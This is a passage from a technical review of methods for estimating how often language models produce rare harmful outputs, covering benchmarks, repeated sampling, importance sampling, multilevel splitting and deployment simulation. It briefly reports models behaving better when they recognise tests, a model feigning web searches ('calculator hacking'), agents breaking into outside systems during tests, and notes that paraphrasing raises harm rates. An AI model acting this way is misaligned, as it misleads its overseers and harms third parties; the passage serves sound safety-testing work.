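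None of these checks would detect a second kind of overfitting, in which every text found is toxic, but all in the same way. A classifier trained mostly on crude insults will probably give its highest scores to crude insults. A search at high $\lambda$ will then return those and miss veiled threats, and a holdout classifier trained on similar data will also label them toxic. Measuring this failure of coverage requires knowing what the model's failures look like without steering.

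### PosteriorBench

Xun and colleagues built their benchmark, published in November 2026, to supply exactly that knowledge. They sampled 50 million replies from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small chat model from Alibaba, to each of 20 prompts taken from real chatbot conversations. That made a billion replies of up to 50 tokens. Fixed text patterns then labelled every reply for seven behaviours:

- profanity
- a Chinese character
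- a mention of ChatGPT
- a mention of goblins
- an em dash
- a word repeated three times in a row
- phrases of the form "it's not X, it's Y"

Of the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour, 108 had at least 500 hits. For each behaviour, the benchmark uses the rarest, the median and the most common of these, giving 21 tasks with probabilities from about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$. The hits are exact samples from the behaviour posterior, so the researchers could hold back 250 per task and check how well a method covers them.

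A method may use the model and the labels to build a sampler, which is scored by its forward KL, capped at 50 nats per reply, and its reverse KL. If fewer than 10% of the sampler's replies show the behaviour, the method instead gets the very poor score of a sampler that always returns one fixed reply. The compute used to build the sampler is measured by counting every reply that the method generates, scores or trains on.

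Xun and colleagues tested two groups of methods. The first leaves the weights alone and uses a system prompt or a steering vector, which is a fixed change to the model's internal activity. These methods needed little compute, but they stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences and remained far from the posterior. The second group trains the model on hits. Plain fine-tuning on hits from ordinary sampling kept improving and caught up after about a million inferences, and none of the more elaborate training methods clearly beat it. No method tested closely matched the posterior while using little compute.

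One of the profanity tasks, with a probability of 0.0056%, shows what the divergences mean in practice. The prompt asks what "get sandbagged" means.

| Method | Inferences to build | Forward / reverse KL | A typical reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.7 million | 3.1 / 4.3 | Defines the idiom and swears in passing |
| Selected system prompt | 19,000 | 25.1 / 25.2 | Swears at the user |
| Steering vector | 33,000 | 50.0 / 47.3 | Gibberish with swear words |

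The genuine hits resemble the first row. A tester who relied on the system prompt would conclude that the model occasionally abuses its users, when it tends to put a swear word into a definition. The two problems would need different fixes.

Even the fine-tuned sampler may not be worth using here. With 3.7 million inferences, ordinary sampling would produce about 208 genuine hits, all perfectly realistic. The fine-tuned sampler is worthwhile only if the tester needs more hits than that, since it then produces one about every six replies.

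Stronger elicitation also made the outputs less realistic. On an em-dash task, the system prompt with the highest hit rate succeeded 99% of the time but had a reverse KL of 32.9 nats. It included an instruction to put em dashes around section headings, and the replies followed that template. The prompt chosen under a different selection rule had a hit rate of 17% and a reverse KL of 16.0 nats. When the researchers lowered the required hit rate from 10% to 1%, fine-tuning could stop earlier. At about 500,000 inferences, this lowered its average forward KL from 10.0 to 4.6 nats and its reverse KL from 17.2 to 7.4 nats.

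The better selection rule needs no genuine hits. For any hit $y$, the tested model's probability is $p(y)=p_S(y)\,p(S)$ and the sampler's is $q(y)=q_S(y)\,q(S)$. Averaging the log-ratio over the sampler's hits therefore gives

$$\log q(S)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_S}\!\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]=\log p(S)-\mathrm{KL}(q_S\,\|\,p_S).$$

The tester can estimate everything on the left. The unknown $\log p(S)$ is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest value has the most realistic hits. The version that worked best also pulls the estimates for candidates with few hits towards the average, so that none ranks highest by luck. This score measures only realism. Combining up to 16 of the best prompts improved coverage, lowering forward KL and leaving reverse KL about the same. Blending the sampler with the original model, and in some settings letting the original model finish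 the reply, lowered both forward and reverse KL.

Poor fidelity also makes estimates of how rare the behaviour is less accurate. Importance sampling can estimate $p(S)$ from a sampler's hits, but the estimates from the best prompt-based methods were typically off by 3 to 4.5 nats, or a factor of 20 to 90. The best fine-tuned samplers were off by a factor of about four. Most of the large errors were underestimates, which in a safety test would make the model look safer than it is.

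The main benchmark uses simple behaviours and a small model, but the prompt-based and steering methods also stayed far from the posterior on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. On two behaviours that needed a language model as judge, with replies of up to 2,048 tokens, every method did worse than on the main benchmark, partly because KL adds up over the tokens of a longer reply.

The rules exclude particle search with many particles. A sampler may use at most two inferences per reply, but an eight-particle search needs at least eight for each independent text. The sampler must also report the probability of any given reply, which for a particle search requires summing over all the populations of particles that could have produced it. Contrastive twist learning was included, but without the resampling.

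Despite the poor scores, the benchmark therefore doesn't show whether particle search is realistic. But the billion labelled replies are public, so one could test this by running a particle search on the same prompts and training a classifier to tell its hits from the genuine ones. A more accurate classifier would indicate a less realistic search.

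## What static evaluations miss and what search can show

A static evaluation runs a fixed set of prompts and takes one or a few outputs for each. Even when every output is harmless, the true rate of harm can be well above zero. If that rate is $p$, then $m$ independent samples all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^m$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

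$$(1-p)^m=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/m}\approx\frac{3}{m}.$$

If all $n$ sampled outputs are clean, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful outputs is about $3/n$, where 3 is $-\log 0.05$, rounded. The bound is 1% after 300 clean outputs. After a single clean output, the exact formula gives a bound of 95%. A tester would need about 3 million clean outputs to bring the bound down to one in a million.

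A one-in-a-million behaviour occurs about 1,000 times in a billion queries. At a million queries a day, it occurs once a day on average, and any given day has a 63% chance of at least one occurrence.

The bound applies to a single prompt's elicitation probability only if all 300 outputs answer that prompt. If they answer 300 different prompts, it applies to the average over the population that the prompts represent, and it barely constrains the probability for any one of them. If three of the 300 prompts each had an elicitation probability of 50% and the rest had zero, the test would still find no harmful outputs one time in eight.

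Many static tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. The bound doesn't apply to greedy outputs, because they aren't random draws from the distribution that users sample from.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it checks only one greedy output per request. They gave five open models with safety training 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without adversarial wording. For each request, each model produced one greedy output, then 10,000 samples at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A judge model graded every output. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful output.

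| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also changed with the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. After 1,000 samples per request the order had reversed, and at 10,000 Llama was 10 points worse. The ranking from few samples is the right guide to what happens when someone asks once, but when many people ask the same thing, the ranking from many samples is the one to use.

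With this many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged just one harmless output in 10,000 would flag at least one output for about 63% of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. The Olmo result is some reassurance. If all of its 17.9% were false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the judge's error rate on Olmo's outputs would be about one in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms would explain only 18 of Llama's 74 points. But the judge may make more mistakes on one model's text than on another's, so someone should read the flagged outputs, at least for requests with only one or two of them.

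Rewording a request can do more to elicit a harmful response than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had xAI's model Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each request, except for four related to biosecurity that it refused to paraphrase. The paraphrases were not meant to trick the target model, yet the estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the most successful paraphrase. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.02% to 45%.

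These are extreme cases, since each compares the original with the highest of 25 noisy estimates. The high estimates seem real, because ordinary sampling from the top paraphrases produced harmful outputs after fewer attempts. The tiny estimates for the original wording are less certain, because 10,000 samples cannot confirm a probability of one in eight million. Still, a tester could sample the original wording 10,000 times, find nothing, and badly underestimate the risk when a user phrases the question slightly differently.

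### From a search hit to a claim about risk

Repeated sampling at least draws from the model that users get. A search like Feynman–Kac steering does not, so a tester who finds a harmful output this way needs a longer argument to conclude that users will encounter such outputs:

1. The search has found a harmful output from the model.
2. The deployed model can produce it under its actual sampling settings.
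3. Outputs like it are probable enough to occur at deployment volume.
4. The judge is right that the output is harmful.
5. No later filter stops it.

One objection to the first premise is that the output came from the search, not the model. This objection fails for particle resampling with unmodified steps, because every token is sampled from the model itself. It is stronger for gradient guidance, which can insert words that the model would almost never produce. For an autoregressive model, the tester can resolve the question by calculating the text's probability under the original model.

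The second premise can fail because of a provider's sampling settings. Some providers sample only from the most likely tokens, which together hold, say, 90% of the probability. If a harmful text contains even one token from outside that set, the deployed model can't produce it. A lower temperature has a milder effect. If a token has a 1% chance at temperature 1 and only one alternative, its chance at temperature 0.5 is about 0.01%. A hidden system prompt can shift the probabilities in either direction. Running the search under the deployed settings avoids the problem.

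Search results are easiest to misread on the third premise. The best search on MDLM returned toxic text in 64.7% of runs, while about 0.3% of the same model's ordinary samples were toxic. The larger figure is the chance of getting toxic text from a procedure that runs eight trajectories, resamples them for up to 50 rounds and then picks the most toxic text. Users' requests don't go through that procedure. A tester can also raise the hit rate by adding particles, without changing the model. In the most extreme case in the language model experiments, Liu and colleagues got a hit rate of 97.3% for an event with a probability of about 0.00124%, so the hit rate was about 78,000 times the risk.

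The third premise has to be about a kind of output, since any particular long text is too improbable to matter. A 50-token text with a perplexity of 20 has a probability of about $10^{-65}$, whether or not it is harmful. The relevant probability is the total over all texts that show the behaviour. Jones and colleagues warn that optimising for a behaviour can turn up instances too rare to occur in practice. They add that it can also miss common failures, so a search that finds nothing doesn't establish safety.

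The fourth premise is weakest for rare behaviours because, as explained in the first section, false alarms can outnumber real hits. A person should therefore read the flagged outputs, or a random sample if there are many.

The fifth premise concerns filters, since many deployed systems run a separate classifier over prompts or replies. If a filter stops 99% of harmful outputs, it cuts a rate of one in 10,000 to one in a million, which still means 1,000 cases in a billion queries. This holds only if the filter's misses are unrelated to what the search finds, and they may not be. When Eshra and colleagues searched for prompts that make Claude Sonnet 4.6 write at excessive length, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of their starting prompts. By the last stage of the search, it blocked only about 30%, because blocked prompts had dropped out. Searching through the whole system, including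 the filter, tests this premise directly.

If only the first, second and fourth premises hold, the tester has shown that the model can produce the behaviour, and the developer has an example to study. To make a claim about risk, the tester also needs the behaviour's probability, which a search can provide if it records how much it favoured each output.

### Turning hits into a probability

Importance sampling, described earlier as a way to approximate the tilted distribution, can also estimate an elicitation probability. The tester samples $k$ outputs from a proposal $q$ that shows the behaviour more often than the model $p$ does, and corrects each hit for the difference:

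$$\hat p_{\text{elicit}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[B(x_i)=1].$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 samples from the proposal are hits, and the ratio of the original model's probability to the proposal's averages 1/2,000 across those hits. The ratios add up to $200/2{,}000=0.1$, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated hit rate of one in 10,000 for the original model. Ordinary sampling would take about 100,000 outputs to produce ten hits.

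The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every harmful output that the model can, but it may still be wrong most of the time. Suppose the model produces a common kind of harmful output with probability 0.009% and a rare kind with probability 0.001%, while the proposal produces the common kind only 0.1% of the time and the rare kind 30% of the time. In 1,000 samples from the proposal, there is a 37% chance that the common kind never appears. The tester then has about 300 hits, a stable-looking estimate of 0.001%, and no sign that the true figure is ten times higher. If the common kind appears twice, the estimate is nearly double the true value.

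Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. They also point out that long outputs make the weights unstable in another way. A text's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If those ratios typically differ from their average by 10%, independently of one another, the differences compound to a factor of about 2 over 50 tokens and about 90 over 2,000.

Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered copy of each model that gives harmful answers more often. They tuned the alteration on a tenth of the requests, keeping the copy close enough to the original for the importance weights, which correct for the alteration, to stay stable. For StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around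 one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two of the models flatter users or make things up in reply to innocent but leading questions. Again, the reduction in samples was largest for the rarer failures.

The agreement covers a limited range. A request with a true probability of 0.1% yields about ten hits in 10,000 samples, which gives a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison leaves out requests with no hits, for which an estimate from an altered model is hardest to trust. One estimate in the paper is $5\times10^{-12}$, far too low for the ordinary samples to check.

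Liu and colleagues later tested the same method against their weighted ensemble on Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 samples per run, the earlier method's average estimates were 31% and 44% too low for disinformation and harassment requests, and more than double the reference value for a request about illegal goods. The weighted ensemble's errors were 14%, 16% and 26%. Both sets of figures come from five runs.

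The weighted ensemble method is a particle search that can estimate a probability without altering the model. Each particle carries a share of the total probability. When the search copies a particle, the copies split its share, and when it drops one, others in the same group take over its share. Suppose 10 of 1,000 particles, with a combined share of 1%, fall into a promising group, and the search expands the group to 500. Each particle in the group now carries 0.002%. If 50 of the 500 become toxic, they contribute 0.1% to the estimate, even though they make up 5% of the finished texts. The estimate is correct on average no matter how the search forms its groups.

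An estimate can be correct on average and still be imprecise. To match the precision of ordinary sampling, the version with the 97.3% hit rate would have needed about 2.6 times as many samples, while a version with a 76.7% hit rate needed slightly less than half as many. The hit rate is therefore a poor guide even to how much a search reveals about the probability.

Feynman–Kac steering could supply an estimate too, since its weights yield an estimate of $Z$ just as those of twisted SMC do. The probability of the set $S$ of harmful outputs is then

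$$p(S)=Z\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\lambda}\big[\mathbf{1}[x\in S]\,e^{-\lambda r(x)}\big],$$

where the exponential undoes the tilt. In the toy model from the first section at $\lambda=1$, $Z$ is 0.00653 and the expectation is 1.53, which gives back the correct 1%. The tester has to use the whole weighted population for this, because the single most toxic text says nothing about frequency. The published toxicity rates for Feynman–Kac steering are plain hit rates.

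Weighted samples are also useful if the definition of harm changes after the test, which matters because developers often revise their safety policies. Liu and colleagues aimed each method at stories above a high toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples to estimate the new probability of a hit. The true probability rose from 0.0044% to 0.029%. Most versions of the weighted ensemble gave estimates within about 2% of the true value, while the two methods that had been specialised for the original target gave estimates about 60% too low.

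### Multilevel splitting and RARETRAP

Multilevel splitting, the rare-event method from the first section, needs a severity score $s$ and a series of thresholds $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$:

$$P(s\ge L_K)=P(s\ge L_1)\prod_{j=2}^{K}P(s\ge L_j\mid s\ge L_{j-1}).$$

The adaptive version chooses the thresholds as it runs. At each level, it keeps the highest-scoring samples (the top tenth, for example), sets the threshold at the lowest score among them, and randomly changes them to produce new samples above that threshold.

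RARETRAP, the method of Eshra and colleagues, applies this to prompts. One run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 targeted responses of at least 6,000 tokens. The top tenth of the first 1,000 responses had at least 492 tokens, and the next two thresholds were 1,022 and 2,243. In the final set, about 233 of 1,000 responses reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long is $0.1^3\times0.233$, or about 0.023%. The run took 3,700 queries. Ordinary sampling with the same number of queries would produce, on average, less than one response of that length. For GPT-5.4 and a target of 20,000 tokens, the estimate was 1.3%.

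These probabilities hold only for one artificial population of prompts. Replacing the second model, which supplies the prompts, changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B produced more than 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.9% of those built with a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues describe the figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The figures still allow a fair comparison between target models when the second model is held fixed.

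Direct sampling agreed with RARETRAP in all four settings where the researchers ran both, but none of those checks covered much rarer events. The method's derivation also assumes that a prompt always gets the same response, whereas the runs on commercial models used the providers' default random sampling. A prompt may therefore pass a threshold because of one unusually long reply that the model would not produce again.

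### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

Comparing these methods requires a way to measure error. If the true probability is $10^{-7}$, estimates of $10^{-6}$ and zero both have tiny absolute errors. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate of zero has infinite error, so a single run that returns zero can decide the comparison.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the tester decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$, it is

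$$B(q\mid p)=\int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite, and $\alpha$ sets the asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates. The factor $q^{\alpha-2}$ makes a tenfold error count about the same at $10^{-5}$ as at $10^{-9}$. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both have a loss of 2.96 at $\alpha=1.5$. At $\alpha=2$, the high estimate has a loss of 1.40 and the low one 6.70.

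Parulekar and Liu compared their version of multilevel splitting, which works on a model's internal activity, with an older method that tends to overestimate. Which method scored better depended on $\alpha$, which sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When the two errors were penalized about equally, multilevel splitting won on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more, the older method did better because its bias made them less likely. Methods that searched over input text often returned estimates of zero for the rarest events.

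The experiments used transformers with one to four layers, and each event was a single next token. Because the models were so small, the researchers could use reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs. Doing the same for a large model and a complicated behaviour would take too much compute. Even so, a tester working with large models should probably decide how serious an underestimate would be before choosing a method. A cautious tester could also multiply the less biased estimate by a safety factor.

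Yang and colleagues score their estimates by the error that 95% of repeated runs stay within, because an average over a limited number of runs can miss the occasional huge error. On GPT-2, for events rarer than one in 10 million, that error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude with 128 samples per estimate. This is a factor of about 16, which is good for something so rare but leaves a lot of room when a developer has to decide whether a risk is acceptable. (For one family of such events, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training costs included.)

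### Forecasts from small test sets

All these methods measure prompts or populations that the tester already has. Users will write new prompts, and a few of those may be much worse than anything in the test set. Jones and colleagues use a smaller sample of the same kind of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among $n$ future prompts.

They convert each prompt's elicitation probability into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p_{\text{elicit}})$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the share of prompts above a high score often falls off exponentially. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then

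$$\log\frac1n=a\,Q(n)+b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},$$

with $a$ negative. The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends the line. Converted back to probabilities, this means that minus the logarithm of the worst elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold.

For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a one in a million probability of producing a harmful output and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 probability, that factor is 2/3. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one output each would almost certainly have found no harmful outputs.

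The main experiments used queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents and four Claude models from 2024, including two base versions. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the smallest of which was 100 queries, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method tended to overestimate the risk, which is safer than underestimating it. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

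Most of these forecasts are for the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a tester can calculate without sampling. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku used 100 to 500 samples per query to estimate the probability that the model would give useful instructions. Its forecasts of whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

Such forecasts could use the estimates of Angell and colleagues as input instead of the single sentence. Angell and colleagues tried a related calculation on the 7,725 paraphrases, using 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, and the result gives little evidence about requests on new subjects. Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts,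 which would not hold for an attacker who adapts to the model's refusals.

### The case for static tests

A static test with 313 requests takes 313 outputs per model, while the repeated-sampling study took 3.13 million. A static test also needs no decisions about particles or steering strength, so two laboratories can compare their results, and a developer can rerun it after every change to a model. The result of a search depends on how hard the tester searched, which makes a difference between two models harder to interpret.

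There is also a statistical argument for taking only one output per prompt. Suppose a tester can afford $B$ outputs and wants the average rate of harm over a population of prompts. With $k$ outputs for each of $B/k$ random prompts, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{k\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}{B},$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$. This is smallest at $k=1$. Extra samples from the same prompt help a tester find out how risk varies between prompts, but new prompts are the better purchase for measuring the average.

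That average is useful only if the prompts resemble real use, and most test sets aren't designed to do that. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and several GPT-5 series models, which makes it some of the best evidence on frontier models.

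The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Where a rate changed by at least half, the forecasts predicted the direction 92% of the time for disallowed content, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts. Overall, they were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

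Williams and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify transcripts, labelled 99% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5% of real conversations. Output search does not fix this, because if a prompt looks like a test and the model behaves better in tests, a search from that prompt explores the model's test behaviour, however many particles it uses.

Realistic prompts alone are unlikely to reveal very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for the bias, which would amount to importance sampling over prompts.

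### Dual use

Searching for harmful outputs produces them, and an attacker may want them for their own sake. Angell and colleagues note that attack algorithms usually try one output per prompt and might succeed with fewer prompts if they sampled repeatedly. They add that estimates of harm probability could guide a search for attacks. Their impact statement, which does not discuss misuse, presents the method as a tool for evaluations and deployment decisions, on the grounds that models with hundreds of millions of users need robust safety testing.

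How much an attacker would gain from these searches depends on their access to the model. Someone who has the weights can already retrain the model to comply, so the methods that need weights probably add little. Through a commercial interface, an attacker can repeat or rephrase a request, but at an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, it takes about 10,000 attempts to get one harmful answer. A provider can detect and limit that many near-identical requests. Rephrasing is the greater concern because an ordinary paraphrase can change the probability a lot. Defenders have an advantage because only the developer can run all of these searches on the full model before release.

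### Agents and frontier models

Most of the evidence on rare outputs comes from small open models and single replies. The five models in the repeated-sampling study have 1 to 14 billion parameters, and none writes out its reasoning before answering. The RARETRAP study tested commercial models only for excessive length.

Developers now worry most about failures involving agents, which take many actions in a row. Xun and colleagues cite OpenAI models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and agents that tried to hack government websites during ordinary data retrieval. Such incidents show that the behaviour occurs, but not how likely it is on a given task.

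Particle search would be harder to run on an agent than on a model that only generates text. To copy a half-finished trajectory, the tester has to copy everything the agent has changed, such as files, accounts and messages already sent. That is possible in a sealed test environment but not on live services, where the search could also cause the harm the tester is looking for.

Williams and colleagues tested a partial solution on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model simulated the agent's tools, with access to a copy of the code and a record of the original session. A third model, used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The study used this setup for ordinary sampling. The same kind of simulation would let a tester pause an agent, copy it and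 continue in several directions, though a search might then favour trajectories that exploit the simulator's mistakes.

In conversations with several turns, the rate of violations depends on who the users are. *SCARCE* (2026) concerns how often a model violates its safety policy per turn when a fraction $\eta$ of users are adversarial. If adversarial turns produce violations at rate $a$ and ordinary turns at rate $b$, the overall rate is $\eta a+(1-\eta)b$. If one user in 1,000 is adversarial, $a=1\%$ and $b$ is one in 10 million, adversarial users account for 99% of violations. A search over replies to innocent prompts would then measure only the other 1%. That share may still deserve attention, since those users did nothing to cause the harm.
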